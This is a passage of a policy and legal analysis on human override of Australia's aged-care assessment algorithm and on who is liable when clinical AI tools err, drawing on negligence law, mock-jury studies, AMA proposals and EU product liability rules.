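On 2 July 2026 the Senate had already passed a broader measure, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill, which the Greens, the conservative Coalition and Senator Pocock sponsored together. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to get a backdated reassessment.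 To become law, the bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor party, which opposed it, has a majority.

Just before the vote, the government promised human intervention in "outlier" cases. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said officials would design it over the winter, and the opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The promise was a change from June, when The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that a "rapid review" of the priority system wouldn't consider human oversight.

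In August the Senate also backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool, according to The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). Such a motion has no legal force. Abolishing the tool without replacing it would bring back the variation it was meant to reduce.

A separate Senate inquiry into Support at Home was due to report on 24 November 2026. Its terms of reference, set out in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025), include access to services, fees, prices and the effects on hospitals. They don't name the assessment tool, but senators can examine it when considering whether older people get the services they need to live safely at home.

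The government expects to offer a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. It has also promised Parliament a report in the first half of 2027 from an independent review of how the algorithms set funding levels and priority. The budget had already set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms. The independent review will address the main question only if it measures how often the levels are wrong, rather than just whether the algorithms follow the rules.

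### Three ways to allow an override

The debate is now mostly about what kind of override to have. One option is to let assessors or delegates change any level they think is wrong. Another is to require a written reason for each change, which auditors then check. A third, closest to the government's plan, is to keep the algorithm's result binding and send exceptional cases to somebody else.

| | Free override | Override with reasons and audit | Escalation in exceptional cases |
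|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest and hardest to predict | Moderate, plus the cost of audits | Lowest |
| Consistency | Depends on assessors' habits | Better, if auditors compare assessors | Highest for people with the same answers |
| Individual fit | Good where assessors judge well | Good for facts the tool doesn't cover | Good only for those whose cases get through |

#### Free override

If assessors had moved 1% of the 212,549 people, or about 2,100, from level 3 to level 4, it would have cost A$16 million a year. Moving 10% would have cost A$164 million a year. Where the government fixes the total budget, that money has to come from funding for people in the queue, and A$16 million would pay for about 550 of them at level 4.

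Assessors would probably use an unrestricted override mostly to raise levels, because they meet the person who would benefit but not the people who would wait longer. The Senate's bill would reinforce this by allowing an override only when an assessor thought the tool had set needs or priority too low. It makes sense to protect an older person from a surprise cut, but a one-way override can only add to costs.

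Research on clinical prediction also partly supports the department, since clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to do so too often. But even with a free override, assessors would all start from the algorithm's level, so their decisions should vary less than they did under the old system, when each assessor started from her own judgment.

#### Reasons and audit

Requiring a reason for each override would distinguish an assessor who knows about the daughter's move from one who just feels that level 3 is too low. A colleague can check the claim about the move. The antibiotic trial suggests that having to write a justification discourages some poor decisions, though it would also discourage some good overrides.

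The extra work looks manageable. Assessors have completed an average of about 30,000 assessments a month since launch. If they overrode 5% of them and spent ten minutes on each reason, it would take about 250 hours a month nationally, or roughly the time needed for 85 long assessments. That time would still matter because about 113,150 people were already waiting to be assessed in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospital, according to ANAO.

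Audits would have to cover a random sample of accepted results as well as the overrides, or assessors could avoid scrutiny by never disagreeing. The reasons assessors give for overrides would also help whoever maintains the algorithm. If 300 assessors in a month wrote that a person was frail in ways the tool missed, the maintainers would have a strong hint about which question to add.

#### Escalation

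Escalation protects the budget and keeps most results uniform. It could also work well for a rare condition that the tool handles badly, because a specialist could review the case.

The new route's weakness is that the algorithm's errors needn't be exceptional. If the geriatricians are right that the tool undercounts frailty, it will set levels too low for thousands of frail people whose cases look ordinary. Suppose 5% of levels are too low and the route handles 0.5% of cases, the share of people who now ask for a review. Even if every one of those cases were a real error, 90% of the errors would remain. The route would favour people with persistent families, unless assessors could start the process themselves. It would also need to give people with fast-moving diseases an answer within days.

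Allowing overrides that require reasons and are audited therefore looks like the best of the three options for funding levels, though nobody has tested any of them on this tool. Measuring the results of overrides matters more than who may make them. The government could test this option by letting delegates in some regions override the tool for six months, using escalation in the other regions, and comparing the decisions from both groups with blind reassessments.

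### Computer-generated disability budgets

Australia plans something similar for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent disabilities. Traditionally, a planner has decided which supports are reasonable and necessary for each person. A 2024 law provides for a budget calculated by a set method from an assessment of the person's needs. In December 2025, *Guardian Australia* reported that a computer program would generate these budgets and that staff would be unable to change them. The plans were then due to start in mid-2026. Under them, an appeals tribunal could no longer change a person's plan or restore funding, but could send the case back for another assessment.

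Weisenberger (2026) criticises the two schemes together in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, and they do share a weakness. A new assessment helps if the first assessor got the facts wrong, but it will produce the same budget again if the fault lies in the method.

The two schemes are funded differently, however. Support at Home has a queue, so a generous override for one person can make another wait. The disability scheme gives a budget to everyone who qualifies, so a generous override would add directly to public spending, and the government has a stronger financial motive to forbid overrides there. Disabled people also have more to lose from a bad formula, because a 25-year-old may live with its results for decades, while an aged care recipient usually needs support for a few years.

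An earlier government tried to introduce standardised assessments for disability budgets and gave up in 2021, after state and territory ministers refused to support them. Critics called the idea "robo-planning".

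## Who is responsible when the outcome is bad

A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag could have acted on it. But if an older Australian falls because an algorithm allotted him too little help, he may never meet anyone who could have given him more. In either case, asking who is responsible can mean asking who is to blame, who has to explain the decision, or who has to pay.

### Blame, explanation and payment

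Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, which depends on what she could have known and controlled. Professional accountability is a practitioner's duty to explain her decisions to those entitled to ask, such as a patient, an employer or a licensing body. Legal liability is the duty to compensate an injured person.

| | Moral responsibility | Professional accountability | Legal liability |
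|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does she deserve blame? | Can she justify what she did? | Does she owe compensation? |
| Who judges | Anyone, including her | Regulator or employer | Court, or insurers who settle |
| Needs an injury? | No | No | Yes |
| Typical result | An apology, lost trust | Retraining, limits on a licence | Money |

Suppose two tired radiologists each skip an image. One image is clear, and the other shows a bleed that kills the patient. The radiologists were equally careless, so it is hard to see why one deserves more blame, though most people would blame the second more. Philosophers call this moral luck. A regulator who learned of both lapses could retrain both radiologists, but only the second patient's family can sue.

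Liability can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Employers usually have to pay for harm caused by their employees' negligence, and a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A law that shifts liability from a doctor to a vendor therefore doesn't settle whether the doctor acted well, and her regulator can still examine her conduct.

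### Four cases under negligence law

A patient who sues a practitioner for negligence has to prove that the practitioner owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. Courts ask what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information available at the time. An AI output is part of that information but doesn't set the standard, so a practitioner who disagreed with the software isn't negligent merely because it turned out to be right.

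| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner follows it | Normally no claim, because the decision did no harm | Liable if a competent practitioner would have caught the error |
| Practitioner rejects it | Liable if a competent practitioner would have acted on it | Normally no claim, because the decision did no harm |

The 74-year-old woman on blood thinners may still die even if the software correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist agrees. In that case, following the software didn't cause her death.

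If the software flags a bleed that isn't there, the radiologist agrees, and doctors reverse the patient's blood thinner, the patient may have a stroke. The radiologist can't defend herself just by pointing to the flag, because the hospital employs her to read the scan herself. She has a better defence if a competent colleague could have made the same mistake. Her defence would also be stronger if she had no way to check the output, such as a risk score with undisclosed inputs. Doctors rely on laboratory results similarly, and courts don't expect them to rerun the test.

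Doctors probably worry most about rejecting a correct flag. In this example's invented figures, only 2.5% of the flags that the radiologist rejects are real bleeds, so her reading may well have been reasonable. But a court could also ask what she did about the disagreement. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a missed bleed is 200 times as bad as the burden of a second reading, the expected harm is 0.025 × 200, or five times that burden. By Hand's test, the radiologist could be negligent for not asking a colleague, even if she read the scan competently. Courts usually judge doctors by professional practice rather than by this formula, but a patient's lawyer could still argue that the risk justified a second reading.

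The patient would still have to prove causation. If the bleed was so large that she would probably have died even with prompt treatment, many courts would reject the claim, although some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival.

When a radiologist rejects a false AI flag, she spares the patient unnecessary treatment, but nobody sues and, in most hospitals, nobody notices. In 10,000 scans she rejects 753 flags correctly and 19 wrongly, and only the wrong rejections therefore come to the attention of the legal system.

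#### Whether the advice is usual care

The four cases leave out whether the AI recommended what doctors normally do, which W. Nicholson Price and colleagues considered in a 2019 *JAMA* article. Suppose software recommends a much higher dose of a cancer drug than guidelines do. A doctor who ignores it and gives the usual dose is probably safe from a lawsuit even if the software was right, because she met the standard of care. If she follows it and it was wrong, she is probably liable.

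A doctor who fears lawsuits will therefore use AI mainly to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes any advice that is better than current practice. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and colleagues advised doctors to learn when to apply an algorithm and how far to trust it, and to press their professional organisations to evaluate algorithms for their own fields. Such evaluations could also make it easier for a doctor who followed a tested algorithm's advice to show in court that she acted reasonably.

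### How the standard of care could shift

The standard of care changes as practice changes. In England, under *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion stands up to logical analysis. American courts traditionally judged doctors by customary practice, though many states now judge them by what is reasonable. As more radiologists consult an AI image reader, a patient could argue that a competent radiologist would have consulted one, and later that a competent radiologist needs a good reason to reject its reading.

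Courts sometimes find people negligent even though they followed the usual practice of their profession. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a useful precaution. The Washington Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). It found ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a cheap glaucoma test that the profession didn't routinely give people her age. Such rulings are rare in medicine and are most likely where a tool is cheap, safe and clearly effective. Few AI tools yet have clear evidence from patients that they are safe and effective.

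Widespread use of AI doesn't by itself create a duty to use it for diagnosis. US physicians report an average of 2.3 uses for AI, more than double the 2023 figure (Pennic 2026, *AMA Survey*). But many of those uses are summaries and paperwork, and only 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist diagnosis. A court would have to look at practice for the specific task. For example, a duty to use AI might arise first for screening mammograms and much later for a family doctor's everyday diagnoses.

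Avoiding AI may also be risky. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) warn that fear of liability can make organisations reluctant to try new things, and point out that older decision-support tools helped prevent errors and malpractice claims. A hospital that switches off its drug alerts to avoid creating evidence that could be used against it may injure more patients and so face more lawsuits.

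In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argue that malpractice law could eventually require doctors to defer to superior software, which would leave fewer people able to notice the software's errors. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the practitioner responded sensibly to the output. A radiologist who rejects a flag after reading the scan a second time has responded sensibly, even if the flag turns out to be correct.

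### What mock juries do

Few courts have ruled on this, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues did so in an *NEJM AI* experiment with 1,334 US adults. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI.

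| Version of the case | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged a finding the radiologist had missed, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher in the bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than with no AI. When the AI had missed the finding too, the share was only six and two points lower, respectively, and those decreases could be due to chance.

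Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that jurors ruled against the radiologist less often when they knew the AI's error rate. Learning that half of the AI's flags are wrong cut the share of jurors who sided with the patient by 24 percentage points in the bleed case but only about six in the cancer case, and that smaller drop could be due to chance. Telling jurors about false alarms may therefore help, but a radiologist can't rely on it to help.

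The most useful figure for a real jury would be how often the software is right when a radiologist disagrees with it. In the brain-bleed example, about 20% of the software's flags are correct overall, but only 2.5% of the flags that the radiologist rejects are correct.

The jurors' judgment may have been rational, since the radiologist received a warning that a colleague without AI would not have had, and still missed the finding. But the jurors knew from the start that the finding was real, which makes a flag look more persuasive than it did when the radiologist read the scan.

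Bettelheim reports that a 2026 study by Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could make prospective jurors less likely to think a doctor had failed in her duty of care. A second look may therefore protect the radiologist as well as the patient. The obstacle is finding the time, since five minutes on each of the 1,142 disputed scans in the brain-bleed example would take about 95 hours a year. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors who fear a lawsuit order follow-up scans that patients don't need.

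An earlier experiment suggests that jurors may be kinder to doctors who follow AI than Price's analysis implies. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI recommended either the standard drug dose or an unusual one. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose as more reasonable than those who rejected it. But rejecting advice to give an unusual dose didn't protect doctors in the same way, even though they then gave standard care.

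#### From the experiment to the courtroom

These participants read short summaries online, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims never reach a jury, and Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2012 that doctors won about 80% of the US claims decided by a trial verdict. Mock jurors, by contrast, sided with the patient more than half the time even when there was no AI, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. The differences between versions are better evidence, because every group had the same limitations.

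Lawyers may act on those differences long before a case reaches a jury. If both sides expect jurors to hold an ignored AI flag against the doctor, the patient's lawyer is more likely to take the case and the doctor's insurer is more likely to settle.

The rule that doctors make the final decision is meant to protect patients, but it can also protect the company that sells the software. In an Alabama case, one of the few rulings so far, the family of a man who had died sued over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer wasn't liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

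### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, people concentrated on the operators' errors and paid less attention to how the automation had made those errors more likely.

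Tom Lawton and colleagues argue in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system recommends and a clinician decides, the clinician's role is partly to absorb legal liability, even if she has little time to check the system's recommendations. The developer can say that it sold only advice. The patient then sues the clinician or her employer, who would have to recover any damages from the developer, perhaps despite contract terms that protect the developer.

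The financial burden on doctors varies by country. An NHS hospital trust normally pays when one of its doctors is negligent, so a British hospital doctor is unlikely to lose her savings. She could still lose her reputation or licence. An American doctor with her own insurance may also face higher premiums.

In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article, Shefali Patil and colleagues argue that people expect physicians to know when to trust AI and when to override it, which can require almost superhuman judgment. They write that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see that person as controlling the technology. Bettelheim adds that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, the hospitals that adopted the technology, or regulators.

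Physicians' representatives disagree about how much responsibility to accept. Medical Economics quotes a speaker on an American Medical Association (AMA) panel who said that physicians using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected that a federal rule on discrimination by algorithms made the clinician "solely" liable, according to Law360. This was an exaggeration, because the rule also applies to hospitals and insurers that receive federal money, and it requires "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm, as the AMA explains.

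Together these arguments show that the person with the final say can end up with more blame than control, but not that this always happens. A radiologist who had ten quiet minutes, a clear image and a colleague next door had real control. If she ignored the AI tool's flag out of irritation, blaming her is not unfair.

#### Does liability make doctors careful?

One reply is that a person with authority but no liability has less reason to take care. On this view, a doctor who could approve 300 AI outputs an hour and was never liable for mistakes would have little reason to slow down.

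The evidence that liability risk improves care is weak. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), and most found no link between a greater risk of liability and better care. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber report that US service members who couldn't sue over their treatment at military hospitals got about 5% less intensive hospital care than patients who could sue, with no measurable harm to their health.

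The studies suggest that limited legal protection for doctors needn't make care worse as long as professional accountability remains. They don't show that doctors would be careful if they answered to nobody, because the doctors studied still had licences to lose, and colleagues and consciences to answer to.

Liability may do more good when it falls on a vendor or hospital than on an individual doctor. A radiologist who becomes more careful protects her own patients, while a vendor that fixes a badly chosen threshold protects patients at every hospital that uses its software. An employer can also give a doctor with 300 approvals an hour more time for each one, which she can't do herself.

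### Ways to share the cost

#### The American Medical Association's proposals

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a brief on liability for clinical AI. It would divide responsibility according to each party's "authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm" (Nonalgorithmic, *Who answers when the machine holds the license?*, 2026). Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. The association argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they control little of its development and use (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026). The brief also targets contract clauses that make customers cover a vendor's legal costs (Bruce,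 *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, 2026).

This is close to the test of effective control. If the hospital with the badly set threshold had never told its radiologists about it, most of the responsibility for the missed bleed would move to the hospital. But a court would have to find out what each party knew, which takes experts, money and time, while the injured patient waits.

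In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws under which physicians "using the tools as intended" wouldn't be liable for injuries that AI causes, Bettelheim reports. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that make physicians use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

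The last of these is the easiest to defend, because a doctor who has to use a tool can't avoid its errors by declining to use it. But a hospital may require every radiologist to look at the software's output and still leave her free to reject it. It would be odd to excuse her for a careless reading because she had to open the program.

A shield can also leave the patient worse off. Suppose a court values an injury at $1 million and finds the vendor 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the radiologist 20%. If each pays only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the patient gets $500,000. If a shield also removes the radiologist's share and nobody takes it over, she gets $300,000. Compulsory insurance for vendors would solve much of this, so legislators shouldn't pass the shield without it. They would also have to prevent the outcome of the Alabama case, because if the doctor is shielded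 and the developer is excused, the patient could have nobody to sue.

#### Developers and product liability

Under product liability, an injured person generally has to show that a product was defective and caused harm. For software designs and warnings, however, American courts often ask whether the maker acted reasonably. One obstacle for US patients is that courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Another is the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a maker can often satisfy its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. A third is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. *Riegel* matters less for AI because most AI devices came through the streamlined route, which usually leaves such claims open.

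Experts also warn that AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings, according to a *Guardian* report cited by MedicalBrief. A patient may have to prove why a model missed her tumour when even its developers can't explain the error.

The European Union has revised its product liability directive to deal with some of this. Member states must apply the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

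Under the EU directive, a developer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. The patient can recover the full amount from the developer, who can then seek a contribution from others. California's vetoed AB 2575, by contrast, would have ended only one defence, based on the practitioner's failure to override. The directive also prevents contracts from limiting or excluding the developer's liability, so a licence term like the one in Alabama wouldn't defeat the patient's claim.

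She can still claim only if the product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An image reader that misses 5% of bleeds, as disclosed in its instructions, might be working as it should, and a patient whose bleed it misses may have no claim. The directive also doesn't cover free open-source software developed outside a business.

#### Hospitals

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital owes patients duties of its own, beyond providing a building for doctors to work in. A patient could use this reasoning against a hospital that bought an untested tool, set its threshold badly, ignored reports of errors or gave radiologists no time to check its output.

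Hospitals are well placed to reduce risk because they choose the software, the staffing and the protocol. They can also insist on better terms from vendors. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from NSO, a malpractice insurer for nurses, recommends using the buyer's market to negotiate for the developer to help with monitoring, carry adequate insurance and cover certain losses. A large hospital group could get such terms more easily than a rural clinic.

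According to Bettelheim, hospitals would rather developers did the monitoring, and argue that they can't easily find flaws in a "black box". This is a fair point about flaws inside the model, but only the hospital can discover that its new scanner has made the software less accurate, or that its night staff have stopped reading the output.

| Remedy | Who pays | Main advantage for patients | Main weakness |
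|---|---|---|---|
| AMA's October brief | Each party for what it controls | Reaches those who could have prevented the harm | Slow and costly to prove |
| AMA's November policy | Vendors, and organisations that require a tool | Vendors would have to be insured | Could leave a gap if the vendor isn't liable |
| EU product liability | Developer | No need to prove carelessness; easier access to evidence | Needs a defect |
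| Hospital liability | Hospital | A solvent defendant with control over local use | The patient usually has to prove negligence |

These remedies work best together. Hospital liability covers poor use of a sound tool, and product liability covers a defective tool. If a patient can sue either the hospital or the manufacturer for the whole loss, she doesn't have to know which problem caused it before she sues.

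#### Claiming the decision and seeking a shield

Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) quotes the association's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". In November the association drew a "clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine, in AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*. A critic could answer that if only the physician's judgment counts, physicians should be liable when that judgment is bad, and cannot insist on making the final decision while also asking for protection when it goes wrong.

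The two positions are compatible if the liability protection covers only what the physician couldn't control. Few people would hold a surgeon liable for a scalpel that snapped, even though she decides where to cut. The AMA has asked for a similar arrangement, with liability "appropriately apportioned" and limits on physicians' liability for AI errors and performance issues.

They conflict if "using the tool as intended" is enough to earn protection. The instructions for an AI image reader typically require the radiologist to read the scan herself. If she reads it carelessly and misses an obvious bleed, she may still have used the tool as intended, but the mistake was hers. The association gives better examples of cases that deserve protection, such as an AI system that recommends a treatment from incomplete laboratory results when the physician can't verify the inputs. Legislators could limit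 a shield to cases where a competent physician couldn't reasonably have discovered the error.

When a physician says that she couldn't realistically check an AI tool's output, she is admitting that she didn't make the final decision in any useful sense, and that admission hurts the profession.

### When a funder refuses to pay

A patient's injury may also come from a funder's refusal to pay rather than from anything her practitioner recommended.

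#### Wickline and the duty to protest

In 1977 Lois Wickline had surgery for a blocked artery, paid for by Medi-Cal, California's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. After complications, her doctor asked for eight more days in hospital, and Medi-Cal approved four. Her doctors discharged her without appealing, and she later lost her leg. A jury found the state liable, but in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986) an appeal court reversed the verdict because her doctors had decided to discharge her.

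The court added that a physician who complies "without protest" with a payer's limits, when his medical judgment dictates otherwise, can't avoid his ultimate responsibility for the patient. Wickline hadn't sued her doctors, so the judges didn't have to decide this, and other courts are free to disagree. But their statement is still the best-known account of what a doctor risks by giving in to a payer.

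The same court said that funders can be liable for medically inappropriate decisions that result from defects in the "design or implementation" of their cost controls, for example if they arbitrarily ignore appeals. The judges wrote this decades before insurers used machine learning, but their description fits a badly built algorithm fairly well. In *Wilson v. Blue Cross* (1990), another California appeal court refused to treat *Wickline* as general protection for insurers. An insurer had stopped paying for a psychiatric patient's hospital stay, and he killed himself after his discharge. The court held that a jury could find that the refusal to pay was a substantial cause of his death, even though his doctor hadn't appealed.

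#### Davila and employer plans

Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, and federal law severely limits what they can sue for. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered two patients' claims. Juan Davila's plan wouldn't pay for the arthritis drug his doctor had prescribed, so he took a cheaper one and had severe internal bleeding. Ruby Calad's plan refused a longer hospital stay after surgery, and she returned to the hospital with complications. Both sued under a Texas law that required insurers to use ordinary care in their decisions. The Court unanimously held that federal law displaced their claims.

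A patient in such a plan can sue for the benefit or its value, but generally not for the injury. Suppose an employer's plan wrongly refuses to cover a 50-year-old's four-week stay in a nursing facility at $400 a day, and he falls at home and needs $200,000 of further care. The plan may owe him the $11,200 it should have paid, but not the $200,000. An insurer whose algorithm wrongly refuses such requests therefore bears little of the cost of its errors. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the outcome under existing law but urged Congress or the Court to reconsider the remedies.

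*Davila* doesn't cover plans for government employees, most church plans or insurance that people buy for themselves. It also doesn't protect the 50-year-old's own doctor, whom the patient could still sue for an unsafe discharge. After the funder refuses coverage, the doctor could face a full malpractice claim, while the funder may owe only the unpaid benefit.

#### What a practitioner owes the patient

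Although a practitioner can't be expected to pay for care that an insurer refuses to fund, she shouldn't let the refusal replace her own judgment. She should record what she thinks the patient needs, tell the patient that the insurer refused it, and explain the danger of going without. If the danger is serious, she should appeal or ask to speak to the insurer's clinician. She should also look for a safe alternative, and shouldn't discharge someone who isn't fit to leave just because the insurer has stopped paying.

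A duty to appeal every refusal would be unreasonable. A physician with 40 prior authorisation requests a week would get about three refusals at Medicare Advantage's denial rate of 7.7%. If a serious appeal took two hours of staff time, she would need six hours a week, on top of the 13 that she and her staff already spend on requests. She could reasonably spend most of her appeal time on the refusals most likely to injure a patient. Once she has properly objected and the funder has rejected her objection, the funder is morally responsible for the refusal, though not always legally.

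Recording the doctor's own view also helps the patient. If she writes "ready for discharge" when she means "coverage ended", a court may conclude that she agreed with the insurer, and the patient loses evidence against both of them.

### When no human could change the result

When Australia's aged care algorithm gives an older man too little help, neither the assessor nor the delegate can change the result. The assessor is responsible for answering the questions accurately, but the department can't blame her answers for an error in the algorithm.

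The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because nobody can fully predict or control what they do. An algorithm with fixed rules doesn't create this gap. Nobody could change this man's result on the day, but ministers had removed the override, officials had chosen the weights, and the department had decided how much testing was enough. They controlled in advance how the algorithm would treat everyone, and they should answer for the errors their choices made likely.

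Holding them accountable is harder than identifying them. A court that reviews a government decision usually asks whether it was lawful, not whether it was generous or clinically sensible, and a successful challenge may only lead to a fresh decision under the same rules. A negligence claim over a government's budget policy would be difficult almost anywhere. Collective action can work when a scheme is unlawful. The Australian government has repaid and compensated victims of the Robodebt scheme through a class action, and in 2025 it agreed to pay them another A$475 million. That agreement came years after the scheme began demanding money from them, and someone with motor neurone disease can't wait that long for a remedy.

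Private autonomous care raises a similar problem. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model state law that would let a company get a licence to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 didn't pass. Under the text that Nonalgorithmic describes, a patient who relied on such a service would have a provider–patient relationship with the company, so she would know whom to sue. But the physician named as medical director wouldn't be automatically liable for the AI's outputs, and the law would cap the damages that companies in a trial programme pay for losses such as pain.

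Protecting the medical director makes sense if she has no power over the software, but if she can stop it, she should answer for failing to do so when she learns of a fault. A state could require the company to give her that power, along with the error data she needs to use it, and hold the company fully liable for everything else. A government that forbids overrides could name an official who must publish how often the algorithm is wrong, explain individual results, and suspend the algorithm if its errors are too frequent or too severe.
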